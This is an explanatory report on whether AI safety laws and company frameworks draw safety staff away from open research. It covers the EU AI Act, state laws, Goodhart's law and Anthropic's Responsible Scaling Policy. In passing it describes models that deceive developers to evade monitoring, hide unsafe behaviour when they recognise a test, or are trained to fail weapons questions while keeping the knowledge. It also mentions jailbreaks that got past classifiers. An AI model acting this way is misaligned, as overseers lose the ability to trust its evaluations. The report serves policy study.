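# Regulatory compliance and the displacement of AI safety research

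## The worry, and the AI rules it concerns

Since August 2025 the European Union has required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California has imposed similar duties since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. People who work on AI policy disagree about how such duties affect AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some supporters of AI regulation worry that it will steer safety staff towards checklists, standard tests and documents, and away from unsolved problems. Others reply that companies would skip much of their safety work without rules requiring it, and that mandatory testing brings in money for better research on how to test.

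In a hypothetical case, a six-person safety team at a large AI company has three weeks before a new model goes on sale. The company's published safety policy promises a test of whether the model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and Californian law requires the company to publish a summary of the results by the day of release. The team also has a half-finished experiment on the open question of how to tell a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The experiment would need all six people for the same three weeks. Failing to publish the summary can cost the company up to $1 million, while postponing the experiment costs it nothing that quarter, so the team writes the summary.

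That may be the right decision, since the weapons test matters and the experiment might have produced nothing useful. But the team will face the same choice with the next model, and the unfinished experiment bears on whether the test result in the summary is meaningful.

### Two kinds of work, and tasks that are both

Compliance work is work that people do to show that they have met a rule, a standard or a published commitment. Substantive safety research is work on safety problems that have no accepted solution, whether or not a rule requires it. The first definition depends on a task's purpose and the second on its subject, so a task can fit both or neither. For example, an engineer who fixes a known security hole that no rule mentions is doing useful, ordinary safety work that fits neither definition.

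An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests for something like weapons knowledge. Running an existing question set and filing the score is compliance work if a rule or company policy requires the score. It may take a trial with human volunteers to learn whether a high score means that an untrained person using the model could carry out the laboratory steps, and that is research. A team can do both kinds of work in the same month with the same model.

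A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model and the tests it ran. Companies published system cards before any law required them. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a card that contains the required information now counts as the required report (AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Parts of that report are clerical, such as the release date, supported languages and a way to contact the developer. Other parts summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, which can include findings new to outside researchers.

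In a red-team exercise, people attack a model on purpose to find ways around its safeguards. A team that works through a fixed script and logs its hours mostly produces a record that the exercise took place. With an open brief and time to follow up odd results, the team may find a new class of attack and start work on a defence.

Counting documents or job titles is a poor way to tell whether rules displace research. When a task combines compliance and research, it is more useful to know which part grows when a rule is introduced. Economists call it crowding out when required work reduces the amount of other safety research, and crowding in when required work increases it.

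### The argument in steps

The worry is easier to test once its parts stand separately.

1. Rules reward what an outsider can check. A regulator or an auditor needs a document, a date or a score to hold against a requirement, and companies will supply more of whatever earns them credit. California's legislature asked for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the findings that open SB 53, which is a fair description of what an outsider can check. Behind this step lies Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once someone rewards people for moving it), the subject of "Why rewarding what can be measured draws effort from what cannot".
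2. What an outsider can check differs from safety. A company can hold a complete file on a dangerous model. "Safety benchmarks that measure something other than safety" looks for this gap in AI testing, and the sections on cybersecurity and on nuclear power, offshore drilling and military aviation look for it in older fields.
3. The same scarce people do both kinds of work. Someone who can judge whether a weapons test was sound can usually also do research, and few people can do either. "Do compliance duties take researchers away from AI safety problems?" turns to the evidence from AI companies.
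4. Methods freeze. Once a rule or a standard names a test, companies go on running it after better tests exist, a process called ossification. "Fixing early AI tests in technical standards" examines the danger, and the section on drugs, toxicology and air pollution sets against it some cases in which regulation produced new methods.
5. So people do less work on the hard problems. "What the evidence supports" returns to this conclusion after the evidence on the other steps, and "Rules designed to reward progress on unsolved AI safety problems" takes up attempts to write rules that avoid it.

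The conclusion depends most on the claim about scarce people. If a company meets a new duty by hiring, or by moving engineers over from product work, its researchers may lose no research time. If the six people in the invented case are the only six it can find, they lose three weeks at every release. The loss to safety also depends on what the researchers would have done without the rule, since time taken from an unsolved problem sets safety back in a way that time taken from making the model more popular does not.

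Rules that freeze safety methods could do harm even at a company with plenty of staff, because the staff would be busy with the wrong tests. *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a version of this worry. Its author, who had worked on AI policy in the White House and notes that he does not speak for OpenAI, argued that a federal safety standard written at once might well be irrelevant within months, and that developers can learn what good technical safety looks like only from real-world experience. His larger complaint was that the US government was holding back new models while nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to show to win a release. He wanted clear and predictable regulation instead. The lack of a rule can also leave safety staff guessing at what officials will accept.

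### The opposing argument

People who expect regulation to help point to how companies behave without it. Safety testing takes time, release dates are commercial decisions, and a company that tests less than its rivals may ship sooner. In SB 53 the California legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. On this view a legal deadline works as a forcing function, meaning a rule or public commitment that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise postpone. The summary in the invented case might never have appeared without a deadline.

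A company that must publish risk assessments needs tests that survive outside scrutiny, which gives testing specialists customers, budgets and access to models. Their work on measuring dangerous abilities validly and repeatably (measurement science) is itself research on an unsolved problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. According to the report, the law's purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on. The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so it describes crowding in more as a hope than as a result.

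Some requirements involve open research problems. SB 53 requires developers to report any model that deceives them to evade their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Researchers have no accepted method for detecting such deception, so a company that takes the duty seriously has a reason to look for one. A sceptic will answer that the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that looks less will find fewer incidents to report. The law requires the largest developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it sets no standard for the method.

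The legislature remarked that leading companies already published frameworks. If SB 53 mostly makes existing practice mandatory, it takes little time away from research but also adds little safety work. Both sides in this dispute, however, tend to assume that the rules change a good deal.

### What the rules demand as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. All providers must document their models and meet copyright duties. According to the European Commission, additional, heavier duties apply only to the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital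 and physical attack.

The Act leaves open how to do this, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The company also keeps a framework that sets out scenarios of harm and the level of risk it will accept, and it repeats its risk assessment at least every 12 months. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance by other suitable means. But CSET notes that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that take another route, so most lawyers can easily recommend signing. The section on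 technical standards covers harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that carry a legal presumption of compliance once officially cited. The Commission checks compliance with the duties, which applied to new models from 2 August 2025. A year later it gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, accessing models and recalling them.

The three American state laws share most of their text. Their strictest requirements apply to a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the corresponding safeguards, the security of the model's files and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. With each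 new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

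| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
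| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In California, no official is responsible for approving a company's framework before it is published. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the internal-use summaries, and the Attorney General can sue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires more than California's law. Companies must describe "in detail" in the framework how they handle each topic, and they pay the running costs of the new state office. That office can also write more reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

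Illinois goes furthest on checking. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year, one with experience of using people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departure from the requirements and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Section 10 of the Act, which the auditor checks, sets no pass mark for how safe a model must be. (Whether such audits work, and what the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 adds, is the matter of "Whether outside audits keep compliance honest".)

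Much of this is compliance work. Illinois wants the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and both Illinois and New York want a filing that names three contact people and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Safety researchers will have a hand in the risk summaries and the audit, though they need not work on the ownership list. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Skadden, advises developers to start building compliance programmes early, with as little disruption to the business as possible, and to consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. Skadden sells this kind of help, but the advice suggests how the work can spread beyond the legal minimum.

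None of the three laws requires a company to spend money or staff time on unsolved safety problems. SB 53 plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered, but this review does not extend to the quality of companies' tests. The responsible offices in New York and Illinois must propose any changes they think their laws need.

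Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a federal administration that has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, with several bills for mandatory ones still before Congress. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed in November 2026 letting state laws stand where they are more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As of 2 December, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

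Each of the state laws requires a large developer to write a framework and "comply with" it, and makes a failure to follow that framework punishable by a civil penalty. The company, rather than the legislature, therefore chooses the tests, and it may replace an outdated test if it publishes its reasons. This weakens the claim that methods freeze. They could still freeze, however, because the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

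The same design changes what companies have reason to promise. A developer could commit in its framework to work on detecting deceptive models, and would then be bound by that commitment. But a company that promises an uncertain research result risks a penalty for missing it, whereas a promise to run a known test and publish the score is easy to keep. New York requires detail, and all three states ban materially misleading statements about how a company follows its framework. These rules make it harder for companies to make empty promises, but they don't make ambitious promises less risky.

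## Why rewarding what can be measured draws effort from what cannot

Rules that reward a company for running a known test and publishing the score can go wrong in two ways, which people often confuse. Staff may spend their time on the test and leave unscored research undone, even though the score is accurate. Or the company may find ways to improve the score without reducing the danger, so that the score no longer indicates much about safety, even if staff haven't dropped any other work. A better test fixes the second problem but not the first, and it may draw still more people away from unscored research if it takes longer to run.

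### A reward that moves effort between tasks

Supporters of tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which the opponents can be right even if every score is accurate.

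In the model, an employer wants two tasks from a worker and can measure only one of them. Suppose the worker is a safety researcher who spends *r* days on open research, which nobody can score, and *d* days on required tests, which are easy to count. The strain of the work, C(*r* + *d*), depends only on the total number of days. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so here the strain is lowest at ten days and rises faster and faster after that. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each test day.

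The researcher chooses *r* and *d* to maximize α*d* − C(*r* + *d*). Moving one day from research to tests raises her pay by α and leaves her cost unchanged, because the total number of days stays the same. Any bonus above zero therefore leads her to do no research at all. She then adds test days until the cost of one more equals the bonus. A larger bonus increases her total work, but all of it goes into tests.

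Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a job that is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. Any bonus for the measured task then destroys the job's value by drawing effort away from the unmeasured one. Without a bonus, the worker does not mind how she divides her time and will follow the employer's wishes, so the best bonus is zero. They used this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive, because a homeowner can check the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail.

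In a small invented example, the value of the researcher's work is her research days multiplied by her test days, and her cost is half the square of the difference between her total days worked and ten. With no bonus, the employer asks for five days of each, which is worth 25. If the employer counts test days correctly and pays a bonus of 1 for each, she does eleven days of tests and no research, which is worth nothing. A bonus of 2 gets twelve days of tests, also worth nothing.

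That collapse is sudden because the researcher gets nothing from research. Suppose instead that she enjoys it, though each extra day a little less than the one before, and would do six days of it if free to choose. (In symbols, this adds 6*r* − *r*²/2 to what she maximises.) Each unit of bonus then leads her to do one day less of research and two days more of tests.

| Bonus per test day | Research days | Test days | Total days | Value |
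|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

A modest bonus helps because the researcher was doing too few tests and is willing to work longer. Raising the bonus above 2 makes her work more but produce less of value. With a bonus of 4, she works four extra days and the employer is no better off than with no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general condition for when a reward is worth offering. Let B₁ be the value of a little more measured work and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. The best reward is positive only if B₁ is greater than B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), where C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the table this ratio is one half, so a reward for tests is no longer worthwhile once a research day is worth more than two test days. The condition does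 not depend on how accurately the tests are measured, so an employer who improves the measure without reducing the displacement can still do harm by rewarding tests.

The real-world evidence is suggestive. Fast-food chains typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit reward for sales or profit, while franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales. The model explains this difference by the managers' duty to look after a business whose long-term value is hard to measure, but other explanations could also fit.

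### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Air pollution rules in the United States allow a cleaner test of whether effort follows measurement, because some monitoring sites measured pollution only on scheduled days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether counties meet national limits on small particles in the air. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal highway money. At many monitoring sites, staff have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let these sites run one day in six and published each year's calendar in advance.

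In *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013 to check the air on the five days out of six when it was not monitored. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so little besides the monitoring schedule could explain a six-day pattern in pollution. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the county was far below the limit.

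Several checks support the explanation that people were responding to the schedule. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day, and when 490 of the one-in-six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same calendar but were not used to enforce a legal limit. Measurement alone produced no gap, so the penalty seems to have mattered. Local governments probably played a part. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. By Zou's estimate, this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap.

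Zou's study gives stronger support to the worry that AI rules will concentrate effort on what is measured than to the worry that they will reduce effort elsewhere. Polluters cut back on monitored days, but Zou found little sign that they polluted more on other days. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the rest. Polluters can cut back one day without reducing their ability to cut back the next, whereas time a researcher spends on a required test is no longer available for other work.

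More frequent measurement mostly removed the gap. Sites that ran one day in three showed a difference of less than 0.3%, too small to tell apart from chance, though Zou reports signs that even this schedule was open to gaming in some places. AI rules could likewise require tests more often than at release. That would catch a company that is careful only when a test is due, but it would not help with a danger for which nobody has a test. (Volkswagen's cheating on car emissions tests belongs to "Regulation that created measurement science in drugs, toxicology and air pollution".)

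Because effort had moved to the measured days, the yearly record at these sites made the air look cleaner than it was, even though each reading was correct for its own day. Some local officials may have gone further and skipped monitoring when they expected bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou tested for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern.

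### How a measure loses its meaning

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed the same kind of failure in the 1970s. As he recounts in his memoir, *Whither Now?*, the Bank's research in 1970 found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank relied on this relationship when arguing for lifting controls on lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down, partly, in Goodhart's view, because banks freed from the controls competed hard for deposits. Other countries had similar trouble, and the measure of money that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

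Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its conference papers identifies his contribution as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He originally wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of his own account, he adds that authorities who set a target often want to show success and may overlook manipulation by those they regulate. An AI regulator that has endorsed a test would have a similar reason to think well of its results.

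*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the social scientist Donald Campbell's law that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about the link between a number and what it indicates, but Campbell's also covers damage to the work itself, so it applies to both misleading scores and abandoned research.

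A proxy is a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure what matters. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between a goal and its proxy can break.

The **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law arises because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework to use an effective filter against requests for help with weapons. It builds twenty filters, tests each once and releases the best scorer. If true quality and luck follow bell curves and vary equally among the filters, those that score ten points above average are, on average, only five points better than the average filter. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning systems, treats it as the easiest variant to handle because a statistician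 can correct for it. The correction depends, however, on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), bell-curve errors do only mild harm, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the very highest scores go with lower quality.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for. An AI company might promise that its model will refuse a set share of dangerous requests. Raising that share from 50% to 90% probably prevents harm. To get close to 100%, the model may also have to refuse vaccine researchers and hospital staff, and some of them will switch to a less careful product. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder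 to predict than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

A proxy and a goal can be correlated without either causing the other. State laws require large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Careful companies may well invite more evaluators and also be safer, but a company does not become careful by hiring more evaluators to improve its report. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI training, where one model scores another's answers. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, the scoring model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

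In the adversarial case, someone with different aims deliberately manipulates the proxy. A company that chooses its own tests, as the state laws allow, could train a model to fail a known set of weapons questions without removing its underlying knowledge. The model itself may also have different aims. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies but expected that later ones might manage them. Researchers now treat the possibility as a practical problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass may itself be evidence of deception.

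A company can often deal with regressional failures by running a second test on its chosen filter. Fresh questions help against a model that has learned the old ones, but not against one that can tell when it is being tested. Fixing causal and extremal failures requires working out why the score and the danger were correlated in the first place, which is research in measurement science. If a rule pays for this research, it helps counter the failures that rewarding a score creates.

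### Which assumptions hold in AI companies

The multitask model predicts the worst outcome for research when testing and research compete for the same effort. If one makes the other easier, they are complements, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is negative, and rewarding tests also increases research. AI companies probably have both relationships at once. In the week before a release, work on the required report takes time from research. Over a year, a researcher who runs weapons tests learns where their results are misleading, which helps her design better tests. This benefit is likely to be strongest for research on testing and weakest for problems that current tests barely cover, such as how to control a model much more capable than its overseers.

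Safety researchers also care about work that nobody scores, and many took the job for that reason. The table suggests that even a tiny reward for measured work ends research when the worker doesn't care about it, whereas a researcher who does care gives it up gradually, and a modest reward can do good. The size of the penalty therefore matters. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that faces the strictest duties, though a lawsuit or bad publicity could cost more. However, researchers do not usually decide how a company divides its staff, which weakens this argument. Their managers answer for release dates and can reassign a committed researcher as easily as an indifferent one.

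A filing duty also differs from a bonus because it rewards work only up to a point. The worker in the model earns more for every extra day of tests, so she keeps testing until she is tired. A company that has filed an adequate report gets no further legal credit for a longer one. If the report takes three days, it displaces at most three days of research. This limit is weaker in practice, because companies unsure of what counts as adequate may do far more than they need to.

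Broad measures, such as the Illinois audit with its review of internal controls, can also reduce the harm, since a company finds it harder to neglect what its auditor examines. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends combining several measures with qualitative accounts. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that several measures follow much the same dynamics as one, and open research is hard to include in any list of measures. In a small pilot study, for example, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping capable AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, by a standard he calls deliberately low, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. A rule that rewarded limitations sections would credit almost all of these papers as they stand, while a rule that required independent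 checks would fail all ten, including any that had made real progress.

The model's starting point, in which a worker who is offered no bonus willingly divides her time as her employer wishes, is the part that fits AI companies worst. Passing no AI law would not produce this result, because companies already earn revenue from more capable products, which strongly rewards measurable work. Safety research therefore competes with product development even without regulation. The model is not a reason to think that having no rules is best, but it is a reason to ask whether the time a new duty requires comes from research or from product work. "Do compliance duties take researchers away from AI safety problems?" covers that question.

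Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy was to split the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong rewards and the rest to another on a steadier wage, even if the two are equally able. An AI company can do this by having a compliance officer file its ownership lists and contact details. The weapons test is harder to split off because it requires the same scarce people as the research.

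## Do compliance duties take researchers away from AI safety problems?

A new rule that takes up safety researchers' time may reduce or increase a company's safety research. The effect depends on who does the required work and how much of that work is itself research.

### When required work adds research

A small formula shows how these two things combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

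Suppose new rules require *R* hours of work. A share *h* of those hours goes to people who would not otherwise have done safety research, because the company hired them for the job or moved them over from product work. The existing researchers do the rest and lose (1 − *h*)*R* hours of research. But a share *s* of all the required hours is itself research, such as checking a weapons test against laboratory trials. The net change in research hours is

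*sR* − (1 − *h*)*R* = (*s* + *h* − 1)*R*

so research rises only when *s* + *h* exceeds 1.

In the hypothetical case that opened this report, a six-person team spent three weeks on its summary, or 720 hours at 40 hours a week each. In the first case below, the team reruns an old question set with a little help from a contractor. In the second, the company brings in experienced testers from its product side, and most of the hours go into designing a better test.

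| | Old test, same team | Better test, extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share done by extra people (*h*) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Share that is research (*s*) | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Research hours lost | 648 | 288 |
| Research hours gained | 180 | 432 |
| Net change | −468 | +144 |

A company that brings in no new people has *h* = 0, and because *s* cannot exceed 1, its total research cannot grow. At best, the company can replace one kind of research with another.

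The formula also counts every hour of research as equally valuable, which few people in this debate would accept. Suppose an hour spent improving the weapons test is worth only half an hour of the experiment on models that recognise tests. The 432 hours gained in the second case are then worth 216 hours of the experiment, and the company ends up 72 hours worse off. People who agree on every staffing figure can therefore still disagree about whether the rule helped.

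Finally, if a company hires a tester from a university group, the company's *h* goes up, but the group may lose a researcher. For the field as a whole, *h* is therefore lower than it looks from inside any one company, and how much lower depends on whether new people are entering the field.

### Anthropic's experience with its own rules

AI companies do not publish how much staff time goes to research and how much to compliance, so the closest evidence is testimony. The most detailed is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a forum post about the safety framework of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the revision that the post defends, so he had a reason to emphasize the old version's faults. The policy was also voluntary, so Anthropic could change it, though Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the change.

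Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for model capabilities, listed the safeguards needed before crossing each one, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's policy is therefore the closest thing to a trial run of the state laws' framework requirement. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

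Karnofsky's best argument for the old policy concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The policy required strong protection against people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without a policy very much like it. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous uses of the main model, largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to respond to customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get the partners that serve Claude on other platforms to run the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas of what was dangerous,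 but a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate.

Here a rule produced research, but this is weaker evidence that the rule increased the total amount of research, because the people who built the classifiers were already researchers. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that this was not obviously a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, although the project was fairly quick and had a useful result. He is also "pretty uncertain" whether the goal deserved all the energy it received.

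The size of the safety gain is also disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under the post that anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, and that this would barely delay someone serious about building a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that the attack he had in mind produced instructions for a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's protections did not cover at the time. Someone involved in that attack agreed, and added that a later method, which took about 40 person-hours, did get past the biological filters. That method no longer works because the team reported it.

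The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But the company also concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder for a thief to copy a model's files. He worries that it therefore neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about the target. Some thought the policy required protection against skilled insiders who already had access to the files, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others aimed for a lower bar, which he thinks the company probably met without the data limits. The multitask model's prediction held within a single department, since effort went to the part of security that the policy singled out.

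Writing for outsiders had benefits. When Anthropic activated the new protections in May 2025, it prepared a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place showed where the weakest points were. Later, when colleagues proposed loosening a filter, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A report that outsiders read can discourage backsliding even after the staff who wrote it have returned to other work.

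Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes that safety-minded employees often do much of the work created by policies like the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that they risk losing time for what should be their top priorities. This claim bears most directly on whether compliance displaces research, but it is also the least detailed, with no figures for people or hours. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thinks the original approach led to poor priorities, in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Both are defending their company's new policy, so they are not independent witnesses, but their complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

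Karnofsky describes a different kind of harm from the next thresholds, which affected the assessment of risk. Most people understood the old policy to require security against state-backed hackers once a model reached those thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that one would within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without a pause that might last years. Declaring that a model had reached the thresholds would therefore have had severe consequences, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Preparation also suffered, because staff could choose only between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would not meet the standard.

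The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. It replaces the pause with regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which the company describes as ambitious but achievable. ("Rules designed to reward progress on unsolved AI safety problems" covers the case for such rules.) Karnofsky acknowledges the objection that flexibility to do the right thing includes "flexibility to do nothing". The policy requires Anthropic to publish the documents but not to make them good. Karnofsky expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and shame the companies with poor ones into improving.

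Critics doubt that this will be enough. Mowshowitz argues that goals without consequences are weak protection once a company decides not to meet them, and he fears that Anthropic will invest less in precautions now that it no longer has to stop if it lacks them. The commenter aysja objected that Anthropic had ended the pressure to understate risks by removing the consequences of admitting them, while the underlying conflict between the company's success and safety would keep growing. But not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka called it unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it.

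Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favorably, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff, or a minimum budget, for its safety goals. In the formula, this minimum would force the company to raise *h*, because it could not meet a new duty by moving its researchers to compliance work.

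The state laws reproduce only some of the conditions that Karnofsky complains about. They don't require a company to stop at a given threshold, so admitting to a dangerous capability need not harm the company as much as it did under Anthropic's old policy. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to the conditions he describes. As a commenter on Karnofsky's post noted, a company that signs the Code may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company makes that judgement itself, and the model's release depends on it.

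Anthropic has put its legal obligations into a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund mention in a footnote. This may let the company set difficult goals without risking a fine for missing them. It may equally result in one document for regulators and another for the safety staff, where only the first carries penalties.

### Did evaluations absorb the field's talent?

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka wrote that about three years earlier, people worried about AI could either ask governments to slow AI development directly or seek conditional promises from companies and governments. Under these promises, a developer would slow down if its models reached a dangerous level. He said most people chose the promises, which required some to build tests at organisations such as METR and Apollo and others to write commitments inside companies and governments. In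 his view, this decision did more than any other to determine where the field's talent went, and it was a huge waste because the promises had failed. When a commenter said he was overstating this, he estimated that the work had taken around 60% of the field's talent and funding.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, replied that METR had not taken much experienced technical talent and that she watches for this when hiring. She thought only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter listed 14 METR employees who had been around the field for years. Barnes checked the names and found that most had never held a full-time technical safety job, and that some had been students, grantmakers or policy staff. She admitted her first wording was misleading, and the commenter still considered it an overstatement. She then listed more than two dozen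 experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic, and a third commenter agreed that Anthropic, unlike METR, had badly reduced the supply of talent elsewhere.

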